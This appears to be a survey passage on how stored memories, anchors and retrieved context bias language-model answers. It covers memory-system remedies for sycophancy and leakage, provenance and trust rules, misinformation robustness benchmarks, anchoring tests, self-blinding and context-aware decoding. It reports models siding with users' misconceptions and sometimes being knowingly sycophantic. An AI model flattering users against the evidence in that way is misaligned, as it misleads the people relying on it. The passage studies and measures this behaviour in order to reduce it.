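At the writing stage, a conversation goes in and a few short statements come out. Mem0 loses the assistant's corrections at this point. Bensal and colleagues tested three remedies on Mem0, with GPT-5.2 answering the MIST questions:

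- A warning prompt leaves the stored memories unchanged. A note after them tells the model that they may reflect opinions or misconceptions and are not evidence for any particular answer.
- To include the assistant's turns, the researchers relabeled them as user messages before sending the conversation to Mem0, so that the extracting model would no longer skip them.
- Prose summaries replace Mem0's extraction. GPT-5.2 summarizes each part of the conversation, including who said what, in 15–25% of the original length. That roughly matches the compression of the memory systems, so extra text can't explain the results.

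To check what each remedy cost, they used LoCoMo-MC10, a recall test with 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten long dialogues.

| | Mem0 | Warning prompt | Assistant turns included | Prose summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, moral | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Sycophancy, science | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy, moral | 56.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy, science | 84.9% | 86.5% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
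| Recall | 73.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

With the full conversation, the sycophancy rates were 6.1% on moral questions and 1.5% on science questions. Summaries therefore removed about four fifths of the sycophancy that Mem0 had added on moral questions, and all of it on science questions, with no loss of recall. In a separate test, Bensal and colleagues varied how much the summaries compressed the conversation and found no consistent trend, so the choice of what to leave out probably matters more than the amount left out.

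The warning prompt was the only remedy that reduced recall, by about 20 questions out of 1,986. However, the warning in the recall test told the model to set aside any opinions or preferences in the memories. The warning that reduced sycophancy was worded differently, so the loss may not apply to it. The test also measures memory for facts, not the use of preferences. Use of preferences fell by 13–21% when Xiang and colleagues added their own caution.

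Bensal and colleagues tested the remedies only on Mem0, and they don't recommend using either of the other two as it stands. Relabeling the assistant's messages led Mem0 to record the misconception and the correction as a single contradictory view held by the user. The model then had the correction in its input, which reduced sycophancy, but the record was wrong about what the user believed. Attributing each view to the right speaker would avoid this error.

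Nothing updates the summaries, so if a user changes jobs, the old summary and the new one both remain, and contradictions build up as the history grows. Zep objects that the test favored summaries because the whole history was one short conversation. It also objects that summarizing everything takes more and more tokens as conversations accumulate. The recall results partly answer these objections, since the LoCoMo dialogues run to as many as 32 sessions. But nobody has measured whether summaries still reduce sycophancy over a history of that length.

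### Storing sources and dates

A storage system can attach information to each statement, such as a link to the source conversation and the period in which the statement was true. *Time and Space* (2026) calls this period a validity interval and distinguishes it from a timestamp. For the statement "The user is in Singapore", a timestamp records when the system received the information. A validity interval records when the trip began and ended, which determines whether a take-out request should be answered for Singapore. Some systems store both, because a user may mention a trip only after coming home.

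*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that selects facts to inject based on their sources and dates. A language model generates candidate facts, and fixed rules determine which value is current. User messages, tool results and code changes are trusted most, followed by documents and then the assistant's own messages. A new value replaces the current one only if its source is at least as trusted. The table follows one fact, the version of the database software a payment service runs on.

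| Day | Source | Statement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Becomes the current value |
| 3 | Project documentation | Postgres 12 | Marked as disputed and never retrieved |
| 9 | Log of a software migration | PostgreSQL 16 | Replaces version 14, whose validity ends on day 9 |
| 12 | User | "forget the database" | Erases every value |

On day 10, a question about the current version returns 16, and a question about day 6 returns 14.

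Islam and colleagues tested this design on simulated coding projects, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the answers. On 526 questions they had not used during development, LEDGER answered 88.2% correctly, compared with 83.3% for the model with the full history and 66.2% for Mem0. Only 5 of LEDGER's answers contained an outdated, untrusted or deleted value, compared with 58 for the full history and 59 for Mem0. The rules made the most difference when a document or the assistant had contradicted the user. On 67 such questions from the development set, LEDGER got 62 right and the model with the full history got 31.

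Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated projects follow the same trust ranking as LEDGER, so this test can't show whether the ranking is right. On LongMemEval, an independent test of long chat histories, LEDGER answered 41.0% of 210 questions correctly, compared with 74.8% using the full history. LEDGER stores only facts that have one current value, but many of the questions ask about a passing detail or something the assistant said.

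Adding a search over the original messages raised LEDGER's score to 74.8% with 1% of the full history's tokens, although the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The added messages also restored many values that the rules had excluded. In the development set of 512 coding questions, the number with an outdated or untrusted value in the input rose from 4 to 193. Accuracy on those questions did not fall, apparently because the model relied on LEDGER's own entry, which came first in the input.

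LEDGER never lets an assistant's message change a stored value, which is the reverse of the remedy that worked in MIST. Under this rule, an assistant's correction about smoking and diet could not override the user's mistaken belief. The rule makes sense for a fact like which database a team runs, because the team knows and the assistant is often guessing. It makes less sense for medicine, where the user may know less than the assistant, so a trust ranking has to depend on the subject as well as the speaker.

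Validity dates don't solve the MIST problem on their own either. In the main condition, the simulated users kept insisting on their misconception, so "the user believes smoking habits are similar" was still true when the conversation ended. In an illustration from Zep, such a belief has an end date and a note that something in the same conversation contradicted it. That could help, but MIST didn't test it, because its prompt contained only the text of each memory and the examples from Zep's system have no dates.

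Another approach is to store different kinds of text separately. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides memory into original quotations, search cues such as names and dates, and factual claims. Each claim must link to a quotation that supports it, and only claims can serve as facts in an answer. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about long dialogues, the system scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best of five alternatives and 37.1 for Mem0. Its score for resolving contradictions was still low at 32.3, though the next best was 20.6. It did less well on LoCoMo questions that require combining facts from several places, where a judge model accepted 70.2% of its answers and 74.8% of the best competitor's.

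A memory can be inaccurate even when it links to its source. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a memory that the fuller conversation did not support, although its cited quotations passed a check. This could happen if a user says "I'm quitting my job" and adds two messages later that it was a joke. A check that covers only the first message would pass a memory that the user is quitting.

### How well records resist misinformation

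*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) compares how memory systems handle conflicting information. Its test, MEMPROBE, has 56 short histories that each establish a fact and then challenge it, either with good evidence, such as a correction from the user, or with weak evidence, such as a rumor or a statement the assistant made up. Questions at the end cover the current value, the earlier value, the source and the order of events. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote all the answers, so differences between the systems come from what they stored and retrieved.

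| Memory | Correct after misinformation | Correct about sources | Correct when an update was valid | Correct when the old fact should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 91.1% | 66.1% | – | – |
| A-Mem | 85.7% | 64.5% | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| Cognee | 80.4% | 64.5% | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Plain retrieval | 75.0% | 64.5% | – | – |
| LangMem | 66.1% | 46.8% | 63.4% | 67.0% |
| Graphiti (Zep) | 60.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
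| MemoryOS | 55.4% | 33.9% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| Mem0 | 46.4% | 17.7% | 28.6% | 54.5% |

Systems that kept the original text or clear attributions resisted misinformation best. A-Mem and Cognee also handled valid updates better than the other memory systems, so this resistance didn't come from refusing to update. Ding and Wu reviewed the wrong answers about sources by hand and found that 20 of Mem0's 27 errors occurred because the retrieved memory didn't contain the source, compared with 2 of A-Mem's 8. Every system made a similar number of errors, 6 to 9, in which the source was there but the model missed it.

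Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, did poorly for a system designed to link every fact to its source. In 11 of its 19 errors about sources, the source was missing from the retrieved text, so the model couldn't use the link stored in the database. The misinformation results rest on only 14 histories with four questions each, so the five-point gap between A-Mem and Cognee amounts to three questions. A few questions can't explain the much larger gap between A-Mem and Mem0.

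*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, compared several kinds of conflict between memories, and false contradictions were the hardest. It gave six memory systems the histories of 12 simulated users, each history about 200,000 tokens long. When a later statement falsely contradicted a stable fact, the best system, MemOS, answered 43.8% of questions correctly, and Mem0 answered 19.4%. No system recognized more than about a quarter of the contradictions. One of the researchers works at the company that makes MemOS, which came first overall, though every system's scores were low.

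Better storage would fix only some of these errors, because the systems sometimes answered incorrectly even when they had retrieved the correct memory. For false contradictions, MemOS had the correct memory among its top three results in 56.9% of cases, but it answered correctly 13 points less often. For genuine changes, LangMem found the correct memory 78.4% of the time but answered correctly only 49.7% of the time.

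### Filtering what the search returns

A filter at the retrieval stage removes search results that seem irrelevant to the question. In their work on irrelevant context, Ori Yoran and colleagues tested a filter that used a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. It dropped retrieved passages that did not support the question together with its answer. This prevented irrelevant passages from lowering accuracy, but it also discarded useful ones.

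Filters for memories have the same weakness. The strict similarity threshold that Hannoon and colleagues tested more than halved cross-domain leakage but made the model miss most of the helpful memories. More selective filters interfere less with the use of helpful memories. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on PersistBench using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems. Self-ReCheck, a filter that Hu and colleagues proposed along with OP-Bench, reduced leakage by 10 to 12.5 percentage points with four of the systems and by 2 points with Mem0. Failures to use a helpful memory rose by 4 to 7 points with three systems and fell slightly with the other two. Sycophancy fell by at most 5 points from a starting rate of about 80%. Another filter, MemGate, had no consistent effect on leakage or sycophancy.

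This is to be expected when filtering by relevance, since a mistaken belief can be highly relevant to the question. Removing such a belief requires judging what kind of statement it is and what kind of question the user has asked. Zep similarly advises developers to retrieve preferences only for certain types of task.

*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this type, called a Router Gate. A language model classifies each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and the question as objective or personal. A fixed table then determines whether to keep the memory, drop it, or rewrite it with a label, such as one marking it as a belief and not an established fact. If the classifications are unclear, the memory stays as it is.

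On MemSyco-Bench, the gate reduced sycophancy about facts in all four models tested. It also kept far more useful information than removing every memory. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44.0% with the gate and 13.5% with no memories. However, the gate did little when a memory conflicted with evidence, and sycophancy on those questions stayed at 80% or more in three of the models. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't establish that the gate worked better than the simpler method of labeling every memory and dropping none. They tested small models from 2024 and scored the gate on only 250 questions.

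Bensal and colleagues had less success training a classifier to spot harmful memories. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict whether a model would abandon its correct answer, based on the question, the extracted memories, or both. They scored it by how often it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Most scores were below 70%, and the one exception, 71.8% for Mem0's memories on moral questions, did not carry over to MemOS or to science questions. They concluded that the memories contain too little information to train a filter on and dropped the idea.

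The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because it had so little data. The test set was a tenth of the questions, or at most 20 moral questions and 40 science questions. With Mem0, the model abandoned only 5.6% of its correct science answers, so the science test probably contained about two harmful cases. The task was also harder than the one a practical filter would face, which includes separating mistaken beliefs from ordinary facts about the user. Here every memory came from a conversation in which the user insisted on a misconception, so the classifier had to predict which misconceptions would change an answer.

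### Grouping memories by subject

At the injection stage, a system can change how memories appear in the input without removing any. Hannoon and colleagues call their version structured memory. A language model sorts the memories into eleven areas of life, such as health, employment and finance, and the prompt lists them under those headings instead of in one long list. In a more flexible version, the model can add its own headings, such as "family".

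Across seven models on PersistBench, the flexible version reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2% of cases. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%. With fixed headings, leakage fell by 5.7 points, but failures to use a helpful memory rose by about 1 point. Hannoon and colleagues found that grouping worked best when the question and the memories clearly belonged to particular areas. It could fail when a memory fitted several headings or was placed under the wrong one.

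Sycophancy fell only from 96.5% to about 95%. A heading marks which part of the user's life a belief concerns, but not whether the belief is true.

When Ning and colleagues applied the flexible version to memories from five retrieval systems, leakage rose by 1 to 2.5 points with each system instead of falling. The increases are small enough to be noise, but a real reduction of nearly 9 points should have been visible. Leakage may not have fallen because the search had already narrowed the list, leaving less for the headings to organize. They also tested only one model, and the effect varied between models in the original study.

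### Deciding what each memory may influence

Even accurate, relevant memories can mislead a model. Ning and colleagues selected test cases in which every retrieved memory was accurate and relevant, so a filter for false or irrelevant memories would have removed none of them. Accuracy still fell from 96.0% without memory to 77.3% with it. Of the answers that had been correct without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory.

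They give the example of a memory that the user is a cardiologist. If the user asks for an explanation of a new treatment guideline, the memory is a good reason to use technical language. If the user prefers treatment A for a patient whose test results favor treatment B, it is not a reason to recommend A. MemAdapter tries to draw this distinction in three steps after retrieval:

1. In counterfactual induction, the model sets the user's actual question aside. For each memory, it imagines different tasks in which the memory might come up and notes what the memory could support in each. It then groups the results into conditions, each paired with what the memory may contribute under it. The cardiologist memory can affect the wording of an explanation but not the choice of a treatment.
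2. In context-aware reflection, the model compares these conditions with the real question and the available evidence. It writes an instruction for each memory that states what the memory may influence, how strongly, and which conclusions it can't justify.
3. In evidence-based reasoning, the model writes the answer along with a hidden record of the source for each main part. It checks that the sources support those parts and that each use of a memory stays within its instruction. The user receives only the answer.

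On PersistBench, this reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy failure rate from 77–82% to 51–59%, depending on the memory system. None of the four other methods reduced it by more than 11.5 points with any system. Leakage also fell with four of the five memory systems. The rate of failure to use a helpful memory changed by 3 points or less with four systems but rose from 3% to 9% with LightMem.

The next table shows MemSyco-Bench results for a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. Personalized use measures how often the model answers correctly when a question calls for a stored preference.

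| Memory system | Average accuracy, before and after | Personalized use, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 85.4%, 88.6% | 75.7%, 70.7% |
| A-Mem | 85.8%, 89.0% | 79.7%, 70.7% |
| MemoryBank | 77.4%, 87.0% | 72.0%, 73.0% |
| Mem0 | 64.5%, 87.1% | 72.3%, 68.7% |
| LightMem | 46.9%, 86.9% | 69.7%, 73.0% |

With the two memory systems that already worked well, MemAdapter raised overall accuracy by about 3 points but lowered accuracy on personalized questions by 5 to 9 points. With A-Mem, accuracy fell by 9 points on personalized questions, which make up about a fifth of the benchmark, and rose by about 6 points on all the others. At those rates, MemAdapter would lower a product's overall accuracy if personalized questions made up more than about 40% of its requests.

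The large gains with Mem0 and LightMem are harder to interpret. A method that acts after retrieval can't restore evidence that the search missed, yet all five systems ended up within about 2 points of each other. The searches may have found evidence that the model then misused. Alternatively, MemAdapter may have had information that the plain runs lacked, since its formulas include the "available evidence" as an input separate from the memories. Several of MemAdapter's developers also helped create MemSyco-Bench, so tests by other groups would be useful.

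Much of the improvement seems to come from giving the model more chances to think. Ning and colleagues compared MemAdapter with three rounds of ordinary reflection, which leave out the imagined tasks. Both methods need three model calls, while a normal answer needs one. With plain retrieval and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average accuracy was 70.4% with no remedy, 84.2% with ordinary reflection and 89.9% with MemAdapter, so ordinary reflection accounts for about 70% of the gain. The imagined tasks don't depend on the user's question, so a system could work through them once, when it stores the memory, and save one of the three calls.

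## Prompts that tell a model to discount or withhold information

The easiest defense against an anchor is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to disregard it. This takes only a few tokens and requires no change to the memory system or the model. Warnings do little to protect people from anchoring, and in most tests on language models, such instructions have also helped little. Developers can also keep the anchor out of the input, but then someone has to decide what to remove.

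### Telling a model to ignore an expert

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used 62 forecasting questions from an online prediction game. In one, the model had to predict the temperature in Ottawa at 1 p.m. on the Sunday of a beer festival. Every prompt included a starting hint, here that it had been 68°F at the same time a week earlier. Some prompts also contained either a low or a high anchor. The anchors were facts for some questions, such as the lowest and highest price of Tesla shares the previous Tuesday. They were expert opinions for others, such as two forecasters' predictions of 60°F and 76°F in Ottawa.

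The expert opinions had the more consistent effect, so Lou and Sun tested four remedies on the 12 questions that included those opinions. They told GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to state general principles before reasoning, to ignore the expert's answer, or to reflect on their reasoning and correct it. The table shows the results converted to average anchoring indexes, calculated from average answers instead of medians.

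| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the expert | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the remedies clearly reduced anchoring in either model. Even when told to ignore the expert, GPT-4o gave predictions for Ottawa that differed by 15.6 degrees, when the forecasts differed by 16.

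The model has no other information about next Sunday's weather, so following the forecast could be sensible without that instruction, but here the model is failing to do what it was told. The wording may have made the instruction harder to follow, because the sentence telling the model to ignore the answer also described it as coming from an expert. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

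Lou and Sun recommend giving a model hints from several angles. On eight questions, one forecast was above the answer GPT-4 gave with only the starting hint, and the other was below it. When they gave GPT-4 both forecasts at once, its answers to these questions moved back close to the originals. For Ottawa, it predicted 68.5°F with both forecasts and 68°F with neither. On the other four questions, both forecasts shifted the answer in the same direction, and it stayed well away from the original, at 10 instead of 6 in one case.

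Averaging the two forecasts would produce much the same pattern. The method therefore works when the hints happen to balance, and a developer who doesn't know the answer can't easily check whether they do. The original answers were anchored too. GPT-4's 68°F for Ottawa repeats the starting hint, so adding both forecasts mostly returned the model to another number in the prompt. Lou and Sun also didn't compare the predictions with what happened, so the experiment can't show whether extra hints made the predictions more accurate.

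### Reasoning before the final answer

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies on two small models, using their SynAnchors questions. Four of the remedies change the prompt:

- A caution tells the model to interpret the question carefully.
- Background knowledge gives it a relevant fact that doesn't reveal the answer. For a question about how much plastic packaging British homes throw away, the fact is that the UK has about 27.8 million households.
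- A second try asks the model to rethink its answer.
- Two-phase reasoning has the model set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and consider how it would judge the question without one. It reasons for up to 128 tokens and then answers again.

The other two remedies change the model or how it produces text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on its own unanchored conversations. DoLa is a decoding method that contrasts an earlier layer's predictions with the final layer's. Huang and colleagues tried it with both low and high layers. The table shows the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

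| Remedy | Llama, two-step | Llama, irrelevant number | Llama, all | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, irrelevant number | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Caution | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Background knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Second try | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Two-phase reasoning | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
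| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| DoLa, low layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| DoLa, high layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |

Differences of a few points mean little because there are at most 60 two-step questions and 40 irrelevant-number questions. Two of the changes in Llama are large enough to take seriously.

With two-phase reasoning, Llama was anchored on 11 of 58 two-step questions, down from 23 of 60. Qwen improved less on these questions, and it was anchored on more of the irrelevant-number questions (20 of 40, up from 14), which canceled the gain. One possible reason for the increase is the prompt's warning against a "reference value". The phrase describes the number in a two-step question well, but it may draw the model's attention to an irrelevant number, such as a sock count, that it would otherwise have disregarded.

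Among questions that included an irrelevant number, adding background knowledge more than doubled the share on which Llama was anchored. The added facts often contain numbers of their own, which may also have shifted the answers. If so, adding helpful context can make a model's estimates less stable.

The fine-tuning results understate any benefit because Huang and colleagues retested only the questions not used in training and kept the original results for the others. Even so, the two-step figures didn't change in either model. DoLa had little effect on two-step questions and raised the share of irrelevant-number questions on which Llama's answers were anchored.

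### Asking for five estimates instead of one

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several and averaging them. Jhang tested a version of this on current models by asking for five estimates in a single response, each weighted by how likely it was to be right. When asked about the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living, gpt-6.1-sol gave probabilities of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The weighted average was 1.925%, almost the same as the 2% it gave when asked for one estimate.

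The next table shows the anchoring indexes for one estimate and for the weighted average of five.

| Model | Random number, one estimate | Random number, five | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
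| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

Random numbers had almost no effect on the commercial models to begin with, so the method had little to fix. Numbers from the "reliable" source, which were all wrong, had more influence on the five-estimate answers in every row. The index rose by 0.02 to 0.97, and in three of the six rows the increase could be noise. The large drop for Qwen3-8B could also be noise, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.99 to 0.77.

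A simple model of the errors explains why averaging doesn't remove anchoring. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus a shift $b$ caused by the anchor and a random error $e_m$. If the weights $w_m$ add up to 1, the error of the weighted average is:

$$b + \sum_{m=1}^{5} w_m e_m$$

The random errors in the five estimates partly cancel, but the shift remains because the model writes all five with the same anchor in its context. The results for gpt-oss-120b are consistent with this. With single estimates, its random-number index was too uncertain to support a conclusion. With five, the 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.42, which suggests some anchoring that had been hidden by the variation in single answers.

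The format can also reduce accuracy. Jhang later tested four models, including Qwen3-8B, on probability problems with exact answers. The average error was 5.1 percentage points with one estimate, 10.5 with five weighted estimates, and 0.8 when the models worked through the arithmetic first.

### Where an instruction to ignore seems to work

The best evidence for instructions to ignore information comes from another of Jhang's experiments, which used 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate runs, they were told that one outcome had occurred and had to reconstruct what they would have predicted beforehand. Half of these runs included an instruction to ignore the outcome and judge from the situation alone.

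Without the instruction, knowing the outcome raised gpt-6.1-sol's estimates by an average of 46 percentage points. With the instruction, its estimates were 2 points lower than its original predictions. The instruction also removed an average shift of about 50 points in gpt-oss-120b and 9 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort showed no large upward shift even without the instruction.

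A shift of 46 points is so large that gpt-6.1-sol may have been reporting what had happened instead of reconstructing a forecast. If so, the instruction might have clarified the question more than it corrected a bias. The models could also use common sense to judge these everyday situations, whereas Lou and Sun's models had little except the hints to base a forecast on. Telling a model to ignore information probably works better when the model has another way to reach an answer.

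Results for stored memories are mixed. The warning prompt in MIST reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Hu and colleagues found that existing methods of correcting for over-personalization after retrieval helped only a little on OP-Bench and often made models worse at using personal information on the LoCoMo test. Self-ReCheck, Hu and colleagues' own method, reduced leakage in Ning and colleagues' tests, but often with a similar drawback.

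Giving reasons why a suggested price was wrong helped car experts resist it, but neither Lou and Sun nor Huang and colleagues tried this remedy on models. Two-phase reasoning comes closest, because the model has to build a case that doesn't depend on the anchor. Arguing against a number also means repeating it, which could raise its score through contextual entrainment, so the remedy's success in people is weak evidence that it would work in models.

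### Rewriting the input

In 2023, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar at Meta proposed System 2 Attention, which removes distracting text instead of warning the model about it. The model first rewrites the input without irrelevant material or opinions, then answers from the rewritten version. If the input contains "The user loves Sydney" and a question about Australia's capital, a good rewrite contains only the question.

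Christian and Mazor (2026) show in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* why it isn't enough for the model to rewrite the input and answer in the same conversation, skipping the second step. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" is always the favorable answer. Each decision appeared in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and in a blind version that mentioned neither.

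For each version they measured the gap between two logits:

$$r = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

The error is the average absolute difference between $r$ with race and gender in the prompt and $r$ in the blind version, so opposite biases in different cases don't cancel out. The tested models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, are now fairly old.

| Prompt | Error, Qwen2.5-7B | Error, GPT-4.1 |
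|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you decide if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version added to the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every remedy moved the answers further from the blind answers, which came from a model that hadn't seen the original scenario. In the last row, the model had a correctly redacted version of the scenario in its context and was told to imagine that it had never seen the original. The average differences between groups were no longer significant, but individual answers were still far from the blind ones.

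These errors don't always change the decision. An increase of 3.85 in $r$ raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 98%, but it also raises a probability of 98% to 99.96%, which leaves the decision the same. Some of the added error may come from the wording of the instructions, which often made the models more inclined to answer "yes" in general. The blind prompts apparently didn't contain those instructions, so the comparison can't separate this effect from a failure to ignore race and gender.

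### Why ignoring differs from not seeing

Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the anchor, $i$ an instruction to ignore it, and $y$ the answer. The instruction works fully only if:

$$P(y \mid q, a, i) = P(y \mid q)$$

Nothing in the network guarantees this. The anchor and the instruction are text in the same sequence, and attention gives weight to both. To produce the answer on the right-hand side, the model has to cancel the anchor's influence exactly. It has little information about what that influence is, since Jiang, Lei and colleagues found that models are often wrong about which words affect their answers. Removing the anchor makes the two sides equal because the model then computes the right-hand side directly.

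A model asked to discount information can also overcorrect. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 slightly favored male applicants when given no such instruction. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' gender, it favored female applicants by about three times that margin.

Christian and Mazor found the same problem with sycophancy. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to do the dishes, and gave the models both sides of each story, changing only which side was labeled as the user's. GPT-4.1 favored a position by 9.3 logits more when it belonged to the user. When told not to flatter the user or take their side just because they asked, it favored the other party by 5.9 logits. Qwen still sided strongly with the user under every instruction.

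### Consulting a copy that never saw the fact

A person can't forget a fact on demand, but software can run a model again without it. Christian and Mazor call their version of this self-blinding. It has four steps:

1. The model receives the full prompt and a tool that sends text to a fresh copy of itself.
2. It writes a version of the prompt without the biasing information.
3. The copy, which sees only that version, answers it.
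4. The model reads the copy's answer and gives its own.

The models handled the second step poorly on their own. Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate. GPT-4.1's redacted prompts never explicitly mentioned race or gender, but under the ignore instruction, a third of them contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Some prompts left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

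Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and tested how the models used the copy's answer. If the copy says "yes" with probability $p$, the probability of a final "yes" is:

$$P(\text{yes}) = p \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says yes}) + (1-p) \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says no})$$

Suppose the copy says "yes" 70% of the time, and the model says "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" from the copy and 10% of the time after a "no". Overall, the model says "yes" 69.5% of the time, almost the same as the copy. If it instead said "yes" 60% of the time after a "no", its overall rate would be 84.5%.

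In the race and gender scenarios, both models mostly followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with any other remedy, and they no longer significantly favored any group.

Self-blinding worked less well in the disputes, where the redacted prompts replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Sycophancy was far lower than with instructions alone, but it remained significant. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The models did overrule the copy selectively, but the label identifying the user was still in their context and could have influenced that decision too.

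The copy's prompt and answer leave a record, so a developer can see when the model overruled the copy's answer. The process needs more computation and time because it takes three model calls, while an ordinary answer takes one. Christian and Mazor suggest that the software could instead redact the conversation and let the blind model continue it. That would take one fewer call, but the original model could no longer overrule the blind answer.

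### Deciding what to withhold

These experiments are a favorable case for withholding, because the researchers knew in advance which facts should have no influence and could remove them with a template that changed a few words and pronouns. Stored memories are harder to redact. To remove the belief that smoking habits are similar across diets, for example, a redactor has to recognize that the belief is false and bears on the question. A model that can do this reliably has less need of protection from the belief, while a less reliable model may mistake the belief for useful background and keep it.

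Whether to withhold a fact also depends on the question. A user's nut allergy is relevant to a request for snack ideas but not to a question about web protocols. Christian and Mazor point out that even fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact rather than hiding it.

Indirect clues can also survive redaction. Removing a job applicant's gender does little to hide it if the application mentions a women's college. Self-blinding also can't hide anything the model learned in training, because a fresh copy has the same parametric knowledge as the original. This matters when researchers test forecasting on past events, since the model may have learned the outcome in training. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Zehan Li and colleagues that reports limits to how well models can simulate ignorance in such tests.

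A developer who can't decide in advance what to withhold can run the question both with and without the doubtful text and compare the answers. If they agree, the text probably didn't affect the answer. If they differ, the software can show the user both answers and the doubtful text. This requires a second call for every question.

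## Decoding and training methods that weaken the pull of context

A developer who can read a model's scores can adjust how strongly a piece of context affects the output. Software runs the model with and without the context and mixes the two sets of scores, for example to halve or double the context's usual effect. The technique comes from *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), which called it context-aware decoding and used it to strengthen the effect of context. The aim was to make models follow a supplied document more closely, because models of the time often repeated outdated facts from training instead.

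### Mixing two sets of scores

At each step, the software computes every token's logit twice, once with the context and once without it, and combines the two:

$$u = (1+\alpha)\,u_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,u_{\text{without}}$$

The software picks a token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to both inputs before the next step. The formula is easier to read in another arrangement:

$$u = u_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(u_{\text{with}} - u_{\text{without}})$$

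The difference in parentheses is how much the context raised a token's logit. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, it equals the pointwise mutual information that researchers use to measure a context's influence. The weight α sets how much of that difference to add a second time. At α = 0, the model answers as usual. Positive values strengthen the context's influence, and negative values weaken it until, at α = −1, only the logits without context remain.

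Suppose a user asks which country holds the men's football World Cup, and a retrieved passage reports that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. Without the passage, an older model gives "Argentina" a logit of 3 and "Spain" a logit of 0. With the passage, the logits are 2 and 3. If these are the only possible answers, the weight has this effect:

| α | Score, Argentina | Score, Spain | Probability of Argentina | Probability of Spain |
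|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1% | 99% |

Spain's lead over Argentina is 1 + 4α, so the two answers are level at α = −0.25.

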